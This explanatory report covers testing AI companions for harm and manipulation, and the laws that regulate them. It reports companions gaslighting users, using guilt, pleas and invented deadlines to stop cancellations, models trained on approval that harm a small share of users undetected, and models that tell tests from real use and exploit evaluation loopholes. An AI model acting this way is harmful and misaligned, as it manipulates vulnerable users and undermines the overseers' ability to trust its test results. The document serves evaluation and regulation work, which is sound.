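In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI companions by having a model play the user. They gave each simulated user a life story built from attributes such as age, job, mood and number of close friends, then wrote a companion character to suit that user and a reason for talking to it that day. They told the model playing the user to try to draw out one kind of bad behaviour, such as denying something the user remembers correctly, but didn't tell the companion what the test was for.

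With 100 simulated users for each of 13 kinds of harm, there were 1,300 settings. The researchers ran each setting from scratch at four lengths. Averaged over ten models, the share of conversations in which the companion did the harmful thing was:

| Turns | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, the first failure came after the companion's opening reply. A low overall failure rate could also hide a high rate on one topic. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in only 3.8% of conversations overall but in 27% of those testing infidelity, which includes the companion telling the user that it loves someone else.

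These figures come from tests that deliberately put companions under pressure, so they don't measure how often ordinary users meet such behaviour. They also depend on which model plays the user. In a smaller comparison of 130 settings, the failure rate was 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user and 5.1% with GPT-4o mini. As a companion, GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played the user and slightly worse when Luna played the user, though there were so few failures that this change in ranking may be due to chance. An operator should use several models to simulate users and report which ones.

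Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, and its verdicts closely matched human labels in a check of 390 of them (kappa 0.95). Agreement was much higher than in *EUDAIMONIA*, perhaps because this judge looked for one named behaviour and most of the conversations were clearly safe.

Liao and colleagues then used the failures to train a guard model, which checks each reply a companion writes and flags harmful ones. They found the first harmful reply in each failed conversation, then labelled the conversation up to just before that reply as safe and the conversation including it as harmful, to train the guard to detect where a conversation turns harmful. This produced 17,703 examples, of which they kept 857 for testing.

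They scored the guard with F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct and the share of the harmful replies it finds. Averaged over the 13 kinds of harm and the safe category, the guard scored 68 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57 on the same task, and the best existing guard model scored 37. But the guard scored only 46 on manipulation, and it flagged 27% of the safe replies. The judge model supplied the labels for both training and testing, so if it consistently mislabels some kinds of replies, the guard has probably learned the same mistakes and the test wouldn't show them.

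### Separating warmth from substance

A companion could pass both of these tests by being bland. Liu and colleagues designed *CompanionBench* to find companions that sound caring without helping. Agents made for role-play did badly on it.

Each simulated user has a hidden list of things they might confide, arranged in three layers, with a rule for what opens each layer. In one example, a woman says she is getting married next year and is terrified. Her hidden fear is that she will lose control of her life, and she will close up if anyone tells her she is overthinking. The warmest reply assures her that the fear is normal and that the couple will be very happy, but she withdraws. Another reply observes that she seems to see marriage as giving up her say in her own life, and she starts talking about that. A judge model labels each reply, and a program with fixed rules then calculates how much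 disclosure the companion has earned.

Separately, three judge models score ten abilities, including recognising emotions, disagreeing kindly and staying with a problem that has no quick answer. They also note faults such as empty encouragement and promises that software can't keep. Reporting abilities and faults separately shows how much the faults lower a score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.78 out of 1 for its abilities but 0.55 after deductions for faults, and the weakest agent fell from 0.40 to 0.02.

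The researchers ran 14,000 conversations in English and 14,000 in Chinese. Repeating the judging produced almost the same ranking of agents, and the three judges' rankings agreed well. These results show only that the scores are consistent, because nobody has compared the scores with those of human friends or counsellors, or checked the judges' marks against experts. The judges also scored models from their own companies 0.2 to 0.3 points too high on a ten-point scale, which the researchers partly corrected for statistically.

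The benchmark has a further weakness as a test for manipulation, because manipulators also want people to confide in them. A companion that earned a user's trust and then used her secrets to time a sales offer could score very well, because the test ends before any sale. Liu and colleagues suggest using such scores as a training reward, but an operator that rewarded depth of disclosure would be teaching its companion to extract secrets. It would be safer to use the depth score only for evaluation, and to continue the test conversation until the companion has had a chance to misuse what it learned.

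### How many simulated users are enough?

The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval learned to harm as few as 2% of users, and standard tests missed it. A test can catch this only if it includes at least one such user. If 2% of users trigger the behaviour, then the probability that $n$ randomly chosen test users include none of them is $0.98^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one,

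$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

which means 149 users. If the companion misbehaves with such a user only half the time, the rate per conversation is 1% and the tester needs 299.

The calculation assumes that test users vary in the way that real users do, so 149 test users who differ only in name would not be enough. If the operator knows who is at risk, it can make them a fifth of its test users, and then 14 test users in total would be enough. But it may not know, since one of those models learned to target users by their favourite colour. The operator should therefore test both a random sample and a group chosen for likely vulnerability, and report the results separately.

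### Testing with people

Developers can use simulated users to measure how often a companion uses manipulative tactics (its *propensity*), but they need real people to measure how much those tactics change what people believe or do (its *efficacy*). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured both for Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

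Participants dealt with a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more in one of three ways:

- **Instructed to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and a list of manipulative tactics to use.
- **Given only the goal.** The model had the same hidden goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
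- **No AI.** The participant turned over cards with one-sided information.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their view again, and the researchers counted both people who had switched sides and people whose existing view had grown stronger. They also offered everyone a free way to act on their view, such as signing a petition or asking to talk to a financial adviser, and a way that cost part of a bonus, which participants could donate, invest or exchange for a trial of the supplement.

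| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions did better, with no clear difference between them | More people agreed to sign a petition; no clear effect on donations |
| Investment | Both did better; the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's views | More people invested their bonus; no clear effect on asking for advice |
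| Health | The version told to manipulate changed more people's minds; the other strengthened fewer views than the cards | No clear effect |

A model that does well or badly in one subject may not do so in another. Results for Indian participants also differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an operator that tests a model in London learns little about how it will affect people in Delhi.

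The comparison with cards can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation, because a conversation differs from a card in many ways. A model that gave only honest reasons might also have been more persuasive than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they measured persuasion in general. To measure what manipulation adds, an operator should include a group who talk to an honest version of its companion.

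### Why counting tactics isn't enough

Akbulut and colleagues also used a model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and invented urgency. The tested model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The 8.8% is more worrying for a company, because a prompt like "get people to support this" looks innocent.

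Although the instructed version used these tactics more than three times as often, it was no better at changing people's minds about policy. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more change. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

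One explanation is that people notice guilt trips and resent them, as they did when chatbots begged them not to leave. Another is that the model used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so we can't tell from the data which is right. In either case, neither a count of tactics nor a measurement of influence can replace the other. A companion chatbot that constantly pleads without success still treats its users badly, and one that rarely pleads may do so at the moments when pleading works.

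There is also a statistical reason for caution about the finding. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new farewell raises the share of users who stay from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise (the test's *power*) at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

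people in each group, or about 3,120 altogether. Five points may sound small, but in an app where 100,000 people a year try to leave, it would mean 5,000 more who don't.

If DeepMind's participants were spread evenly, each subject area had about 1,120 people per condition, including about 370 from each country. By the same formula, those samples are large enough to detect differences of about 6 points within a subject area and about 10 points within one country in that area. The belief measures had even less power, because each counted only some of the participants. So the two versions of the AI may well have differed by a few points without anyone being able to tell.

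### What the ethics review allowed

A review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the experiments. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in such a study would be indefensible, so they made the stakes very low. The largest bonus was a few pounds or dollars. They invented the charities, the investment funds and the supplements, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. At the end, all participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had happened, then had to pass a quiz on it.

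This is a reasonable compromise, but it limits what we can conclude from the results. If a model gets people to give up part of a £3 bonus, we still don't know how well it could manipulate them in decisions about their savings or marriage. The researchers also say they didn't test companionship or romance.

An operator could run a similar experiment on cancellation. The operator could recruit adult volunteers for a study of chatbots, give them a companion and a small budget for a few weeks, and then ask whether they want to spend the rest of the money on renewing. Some would get a plain farewell and others the farewell being tested. The operator should exclude people in crisis, return any money the tactic cost participants, and explain the tactic before asking those who renewed whether they are glad they did. The experiment would still miss the people most attached to a companion, because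 few of them would want to start a new one for a study.

### DeepMind's manipulation threshold

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that DeepMind based its testing of Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations. It also reports that the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities in advanced models, now includes an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. This level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

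It isn't obvious how the experimental results relate to the threshold. The experiments measure small changes in low-stakes choices, and King cautions that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The threshold is also far above the level of manipulation that would matter to a companion's users. A model could be well below it and still make thousands of people feel guilty for cancelling, so an operator can't treat its supplier's safety report as a test of its own product.

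### Monitoring real use

After release, the operator can look at what its companion does with real users. Two large developers have published figures from their own products.

For *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (January 2026), Anthropic had a model examine about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. The model assessed whether each conversation might make the user's beliefs less accurate, give her value judgements that aren't really her own, or lead her to act against her own values. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted values in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations where these risks were greater, which is further evidence against using ratings as a reward.

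OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week (150,000 per 100 million) and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company wanted to separate ordinary use from attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

The two companies' figures are not comparable. One company counts conversations, while OpenAI counts users or messages. A user who sends hundreds of ordinary messages and one desperate one can count toward OpenAI's user figure while barely affecting its message figure. The companies also looked for different things. Both companies' figures come from general-purpose chatbots, and rates would very likely be higher on a companion app, whose users come for intimacy.

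Judging harm from a transcript is harder. A conversation rarely reveals what the person did next, so Anthropic measured only the *potential* for distortion. Suppose the woman in the cancellation example writes to her companion for two hours every night. The log could look the same whether she also phones her sister every morning or has stopped answering her sister's calls. If the companion talks her out of a friendship and she never mentions the friend again, the log from then on shows only contented evenings. Experts find such judgements hard too. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

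Automatic detectors have more trouble with real conversations than with simulated ones. Liao and colleagues tried their guard on 1,391 real companion conversations, of which 420 were harmful. Its published accuracy and F1 imply that it found about 133 of the harmful ones, or 32%, and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others. If 1% of an app's conversations are harmful, then out of every 10,000 the guard would flag roughly

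$$100 \times 0.32 = 32 \text{ harmful ones} \quad\text{and}\quad 9{,}900 \times 0.083 \approx 820 \text{ harmless ones}.$$

About one flag in 27 would be right, and the guard would miss two-thirds of the harmful conversations. It can still help reviewers decide what to read first, but it shouldn't interrupt users by itself. The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how much harm there is.

A change in a measurement is easier to interpret than its level. If the share of users' goodbyes that the system answers with a question doubles the week after an update, the operator has reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how harmful each question is. The operator should also review a random sample of unflagged conversations to find what the detector misses. To learn about effects that don't appear in the conversations, it has to ask users, including those who have stopped using the system.

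Monitoring involves reading intimate conversations, so the limits on reusing what users confide apply to it too. An operator should ask users before including them, remove names and give reviewers only what they need. Users who decline may differ from those who agree, so the operator will have to accept that the conversations it reviews may not represent all users.

### What a pass shows

Suppose the companion talks to 149 varied simulated users who want to cancel and never invents a deadline. The operator can conclude that this version, with this prompt, probably invents one for fewer than 2% of users like these, but not that it never does.

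Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This matters even if a companion has no intent to deceive, because training with simulated users who write in a recognisably artificial way can leave a model well behaved only with them. Operators can reduce the problem by basing test messages on real ones and by comparing test results with what monitoring finds. If the companion pleads with real users but never with simulated ones, the simulation is unrealistic.

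A test or survey becomes less reliable when a developer tries version after version of the companion until one passes. The developer should therefore keep some test conversations hidden from the people adjusting the companion, and replace them once they have influenced a decision. A new model, prompt, memory feature or price can change what the companion does, so an earlier pass no longer counts after the operator changes any of them.

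An operator learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. A single transcript in which the companion invents a deadline proves that it can do so, and if the companion is still rewarded for renewals, the operator has good reason to expect more invented deadlines.

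## Meeting the legal limits

An AI companion can pass all of its operator's tests and still be illegal, because legislators have begun to regulate some of these design decisions. Most of their rules require disclosures from operators, ban particular features, ban certain effects on people, or require operators to assess their own products.

| Kind of rule | Example | What a designer has to do | What is hard to prove |
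|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York's Article 47: tell users that they aren't talking to a human | Show the notice on time | Very little |
| Banned features | New York's Article 48: no flattering of minors | Remove the feature for anyone who hasn't passed an age check | Whether a given reply counts |
| Banned effects | EU AI Act: no manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Predict what the product does to people and prevent it | That the product caused the decision and the harm |
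| Duties to assess | California's SB 1119: yearly risk assessments and independent audits | Test the product, keep records and let outsiders check them | That the assessment was any good |

### Disclosure

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design any AI system that talks to people, including sales agents and companions, so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act also makes some users of AI label deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. A man who courts someone with AI-written messages doesn't have to label them, because they are private.

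New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025, applies only to companions, which it defines as systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, operators must tell users they aren't communicating with a human, according to The Indian Express. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law). The state attorney general can seek penalties, which help fund suicide prevention, according to WSHU (2025). California's 2025 law, SB 243, also requires reminders that a chatbot isn't human.

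China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' client alert *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must also remind her that she is dealing with an AI and tell her how long she has been talking after every two hours of continuous use. An operator could satisfy both New York's timetable and China's by telling users every two hours that they are dealing with an AI and how long they have been talking.

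Disclosure rules are easy to follow and enforce, since anyone can check whether the notice appeared. But most companion users already know they are talking to software, and all four replies in the cancellation example would be legal as long as the notice appeared on time. Disclosure is more useful to people who didn't choose the conversation. New York's law doesn't protect many of them, because it covers only companions and not, for example, sales agents that phone strangers.

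### Banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Article 48 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features":

- **Posing as a person.** The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or deceive minors about being a machine.
- **Posing as a friend or an authority.** It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, present its outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals, or flatter her.
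- **Probing and remembering.** It may not ask about her feelings unprompted, or use personal information that she gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
- **Harmful content.** It may not promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, or produce sexually explicit material.
- **Engagement before safety.** It may not put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails.
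- **Anything the attorney general adds.** She can ban other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The law applies much more broadly than its title suggests. It covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that keeps adapting its responses, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts tools solely for customer service, product information, or research and technical help, but only if they can't discuss anything else. It also exempts companies' internal tools.

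It also affects adults, because an operator may offer the twelve features only to someone whose age it has checked by an approved method. The operator can take a user's word that she is a child, but not that she is an adult. An adult New Yorker who declines the check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

The attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation, and can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If a court counted each affected user as one violation, a company that sent banned messages to 1,000 users could face penalties of up to $25 million. The company couldn't avoid liability through its terms of service, because the law voids any clause that waives it.

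The main advantage of a list like this is that a designer can check transcripts against it. Its main weakness is that it misses whatever the legislators left off. The twelve features don't include the false deadline, for example. The law also doesn't stop an exempt customer-service bot from flattering a fifteen-year-old into buying a phone.

China also bans providers from offering minors a virtual partner or family member, and it requires a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other human-like services. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a similar ban in California, where for four years companies may not make or sell toys with chatbots for children under 16.

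China's rule on leaving is the best of these for adults. A provider must offer an easy way out, such as a button or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and not obstruct her by continuing the conversation. This rules out a tactic that worked well in the farewell experiments, in which a chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. A regulator can test compliance by trying to end a few hundred conversations and checking how the chatbot responds.

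### Banned effects: the EU's test

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to companies that sell, supply or use an AI system, and it bans harmful manipulation in any form. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The guidelines are still the fullest official account of what an authority would have to show.

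The ban applies only if the system uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that anyone intended the manipulation. A system can breach the ban if it picked up manipulation from its training data, or learned it because manipulative responses got human approval during reinforcement learning. The ban can also cover open pressure, such as a guilt trip, if the person can't resist it. It does not cover incidental manipulation, as long as the provider took suitable precautions against harm.

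The technique must have a *material distortion of behaviour* as its aim or effect. This means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation was personalised. They can act before anyone's behaviour has changed if the system is likely to change it. Distortion is easier to prove when a company tests its messages, as in the cancellation example, because the company's own figures show which messages changed people's decisions.

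*Significant harm* is much harder to prove. It can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A company that tricks 100,000 people into paying $15 for one more month has taken $1.5 million, but it may well escape the ban because each person's loss is small.

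The Commission gives examples of AI companions that the ban covers and ones that it doesn't. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour, the kind of harm the ban covers. Another is human-like and engaging but is legal because it isn't likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependence. The same app could fit the first description for one user and the second for another, so an operator can't tell whether its app is legal without finding out what happens to the people who use it most.

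Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It doesn't require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but the vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For example, the Commission thinks a system that simulates emotion can exploit children by fostering unhealthy attachment. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a). So a company would run a greater legal risk by timing sales offers for users who had just lost their jobs than for users who had just separated from a partner, though it is hard to see a moral reason for the difference.

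The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out pleas on paying customers can't avoid the ban by calling it research. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Pingen (2025).

The ban also protects people other than the user. Suppose the woman in the cancellation example asks her AI companion to help her win back her husband. The Act puts no duties on her, because her use is purely personal, but the company remains responsible if its system is likely to manipulate him and cause him significant harm. The exemption for personal use doesn't cover crimes, so a romance scammer can't rely on it.

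### Other bans on effects

Europe's consumer law is a better tool against the false deadline because it has no threshold of significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something she otherwise wouldn't. Even accurate information can be misleading under the directive if its presentation distorts her decision, as a warning about lost chat history might if it doesn't mention the download button. The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure people.

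Some campaigners want the EU to go further in its proposed Digital Fairness Act. Their ideas include restricting advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support, imposing a duty of care for such products, and having independent assessors rate AI companions, much as Europe rates cars for crash safety. Operators don't have to comply with any of these proposals yet.

China's measures forbid providers to cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or emotionally manipulate users into making unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Unlike the EU's ban, these rules don't require significant harm. Providers also may not design a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction, so a reward for longer sessions could be evidence against a company even before anyone is harmed. The rules cover only services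 that offer ongoing emotional interaction, which excludes customer service, and they probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

The fines are tiny compared with Europe's. The maximum fine for a serious violation is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if it endangers life and health. A company will worry more about losing its service, since the authorities can order the service to stop, and app stores must check that a companion has completed its safety filings before listing it.

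U.S. states can also use general consumer protection law, without waiting for a law about chatbots. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Arab News, they allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. No court has established any of these claims. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The incidents may all predate August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers.

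If the states win on the claims about safety testing, a company could be liable for what it tells the public as well as for what its chatbot does. An operator shouldn't advertise a companion chatbot as safe for lonely people just because it passed a test with simulated users.

### Duties to assess

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents are suing OpenAI. Operators of companion chatbots must assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent child-safety audits. This is the first American law to require such audits, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026)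 reports that developers must also show how they tried to remove the risks they found.

The law also requires operators to tell parents when a child turns off safety settings and, in certain cases, when a child threatens self-harm, according to Mondaq and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

China requires a safety assessment before an AI companion launches, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment report goes to the provincial authorities and must cover training data, users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider recognises and handles emergencies.

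The EU's ban gives providers a weaker incentive to do the same. If a system is later found to manipulate people, a provider that foresaw the risk and took reasonable precautions is in a much better legal position than one that never checked for it.

Of the four kinds of rule, only duties to assess make a company search for problems the legislators hadn't thought of, such as a model that manipulates only 2% of users. But a company can meet these duties with poor tests, such as ones that check only opening replies. A good auditor would ask to see the training reward, the results of every retention test and a sample of conversations that the company's detector didn't flag. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 may mean that the law is workable, or that it requires little of a company that already does much of this.

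### Objections

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". She is right about several items in the law. If a student asks for feedback and the chatbot replies that her opening paragraph is strong, it may have given a personal opinion, flattered her or simply answered. The model judge and the human labellers in the *EUDAIMONIA* tests often disagreed about flattery, so courts will probably find such cases hard too.

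The ban on unprompted questions about feelings could also make a cautious company reluctant to ask a teenager whether she is thinking of hurting herself. If she has said so, the question is a direct response, and Article 47's duties on suicidal users still apply. If she has only hinted at it, the text is less clear about whether the company may ask. The attorney general can write clarifying rules and should address this case first.

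*Speech.* NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a separate law that requires social media platforms to show users a health warning. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) accuses the state of forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces. A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law in November 2025, and Colorado is appealing, according to *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'* (Stempel).

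That suit isn't about chatbots, and its argument seems weaker against Article 47. Telling someone that she is talking to a machine states a plain fact, whereas people still argue about how far social media harms mental health. Article 48 raises a different problem because it restricts what a chatbot may express, including opinions. A rule against obstructing someone who wants to leave is easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the chatbot discusses. Content rules can also extend beyond manipulation, as in China's measures, where the article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values".

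*Privacy.* In *New York Will Force Unskippable Warnings On Social Media*, Frieth (2026) objects that New York's chatbot law reserves full features for people whose age a company has checked. This matters more for companion chatbots than for most websites, because a leak could link users' identities to their sexual conversations. The law addresses part of the objection. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks are in force, operators must offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions.

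Those detailed rules come under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. NetChoice appears to have challenged that act too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*). Even if the suit succeeds, operators may still have to check ages, because the chatbot law has its own standard that applies when the other rules aren't in effect.

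Protecting people in crisis also reduces their privacy. Chinese providers must ask users for a guardian or emergency contact and get in touch with that person when a life is in danger. A teenager who is afraid of her parents may stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert them, though not alerting them could be worse if she is about to hurt herself. The right answer probably depends on the family, which the operator knows very little about.

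*Freedom.* The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo against an earlier version of Article 48, exaggerates in arguing that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. A chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to be a friend. But the limit on memory would make chatbots less useful. For example, a general chatbot couldn't use what a sixteen-year-old told it last week about her dyslexia to lay out today's homework in a way she can read.

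The Business Council also complains that the bill contradicts itself on age. The bill defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, which sounds lenient towards companies that don't know, but it also requires them to check everyone's age before offering the features. A designer should follow the stricter requirement and assume that not knowing is no defence.

California's governor has been more reluctant to restrict access. In 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't talk about sex or encourage self-harm, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

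The strongest complaint about the legal limits for adults concerns the rules against dependence, because a Chinese provider risks breaking the law if it gives a user the clingy character she asked for.

### The cancellation under these rules

The confirmation is legal everywhere. The table applies the rules to the other three replies, although a court could read some of them differently.

| Rule | Warning | Plea | False deadline |
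|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York's Article 48, age not checked | Probably allowed | Banned | Not on the list |
| New York's Article 48, confirmed adult | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed if honest | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | Risky if it hides the download | Possibly banned as aggressive | Very likely banned |
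| China's measures | Doubtful if it delays her exit | Very likely banned | Very likely banned |

The plea breaks at least three of New York's rules for users whose age has not been checked, because in it the AI claims human emotions, implies a personal relationship and makes an emotional appeal. Once the woman proves that she is an adult, Article 48 no longer protects her. She would have to rely on general consumer law, and it would be easier to argue that a false deadline deceived her than that a sad message did.

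In China, she could cite the rule on leaving, if a request to cancel counts as a request to exit. She could also copy her chat history before she leaves, because providers must let users copy and delete it.

The plea could become a case under the EU AI Act if she stays for another year, stops seeing friends and becomes seriously depressed. An authority would still have to show that the companion contributed to this harm and that her separation wasn't the only cause. If the company's records show that it tested the plea, saw renewals rise and kept the message, the company will struggle to argue that the effect was incidental.
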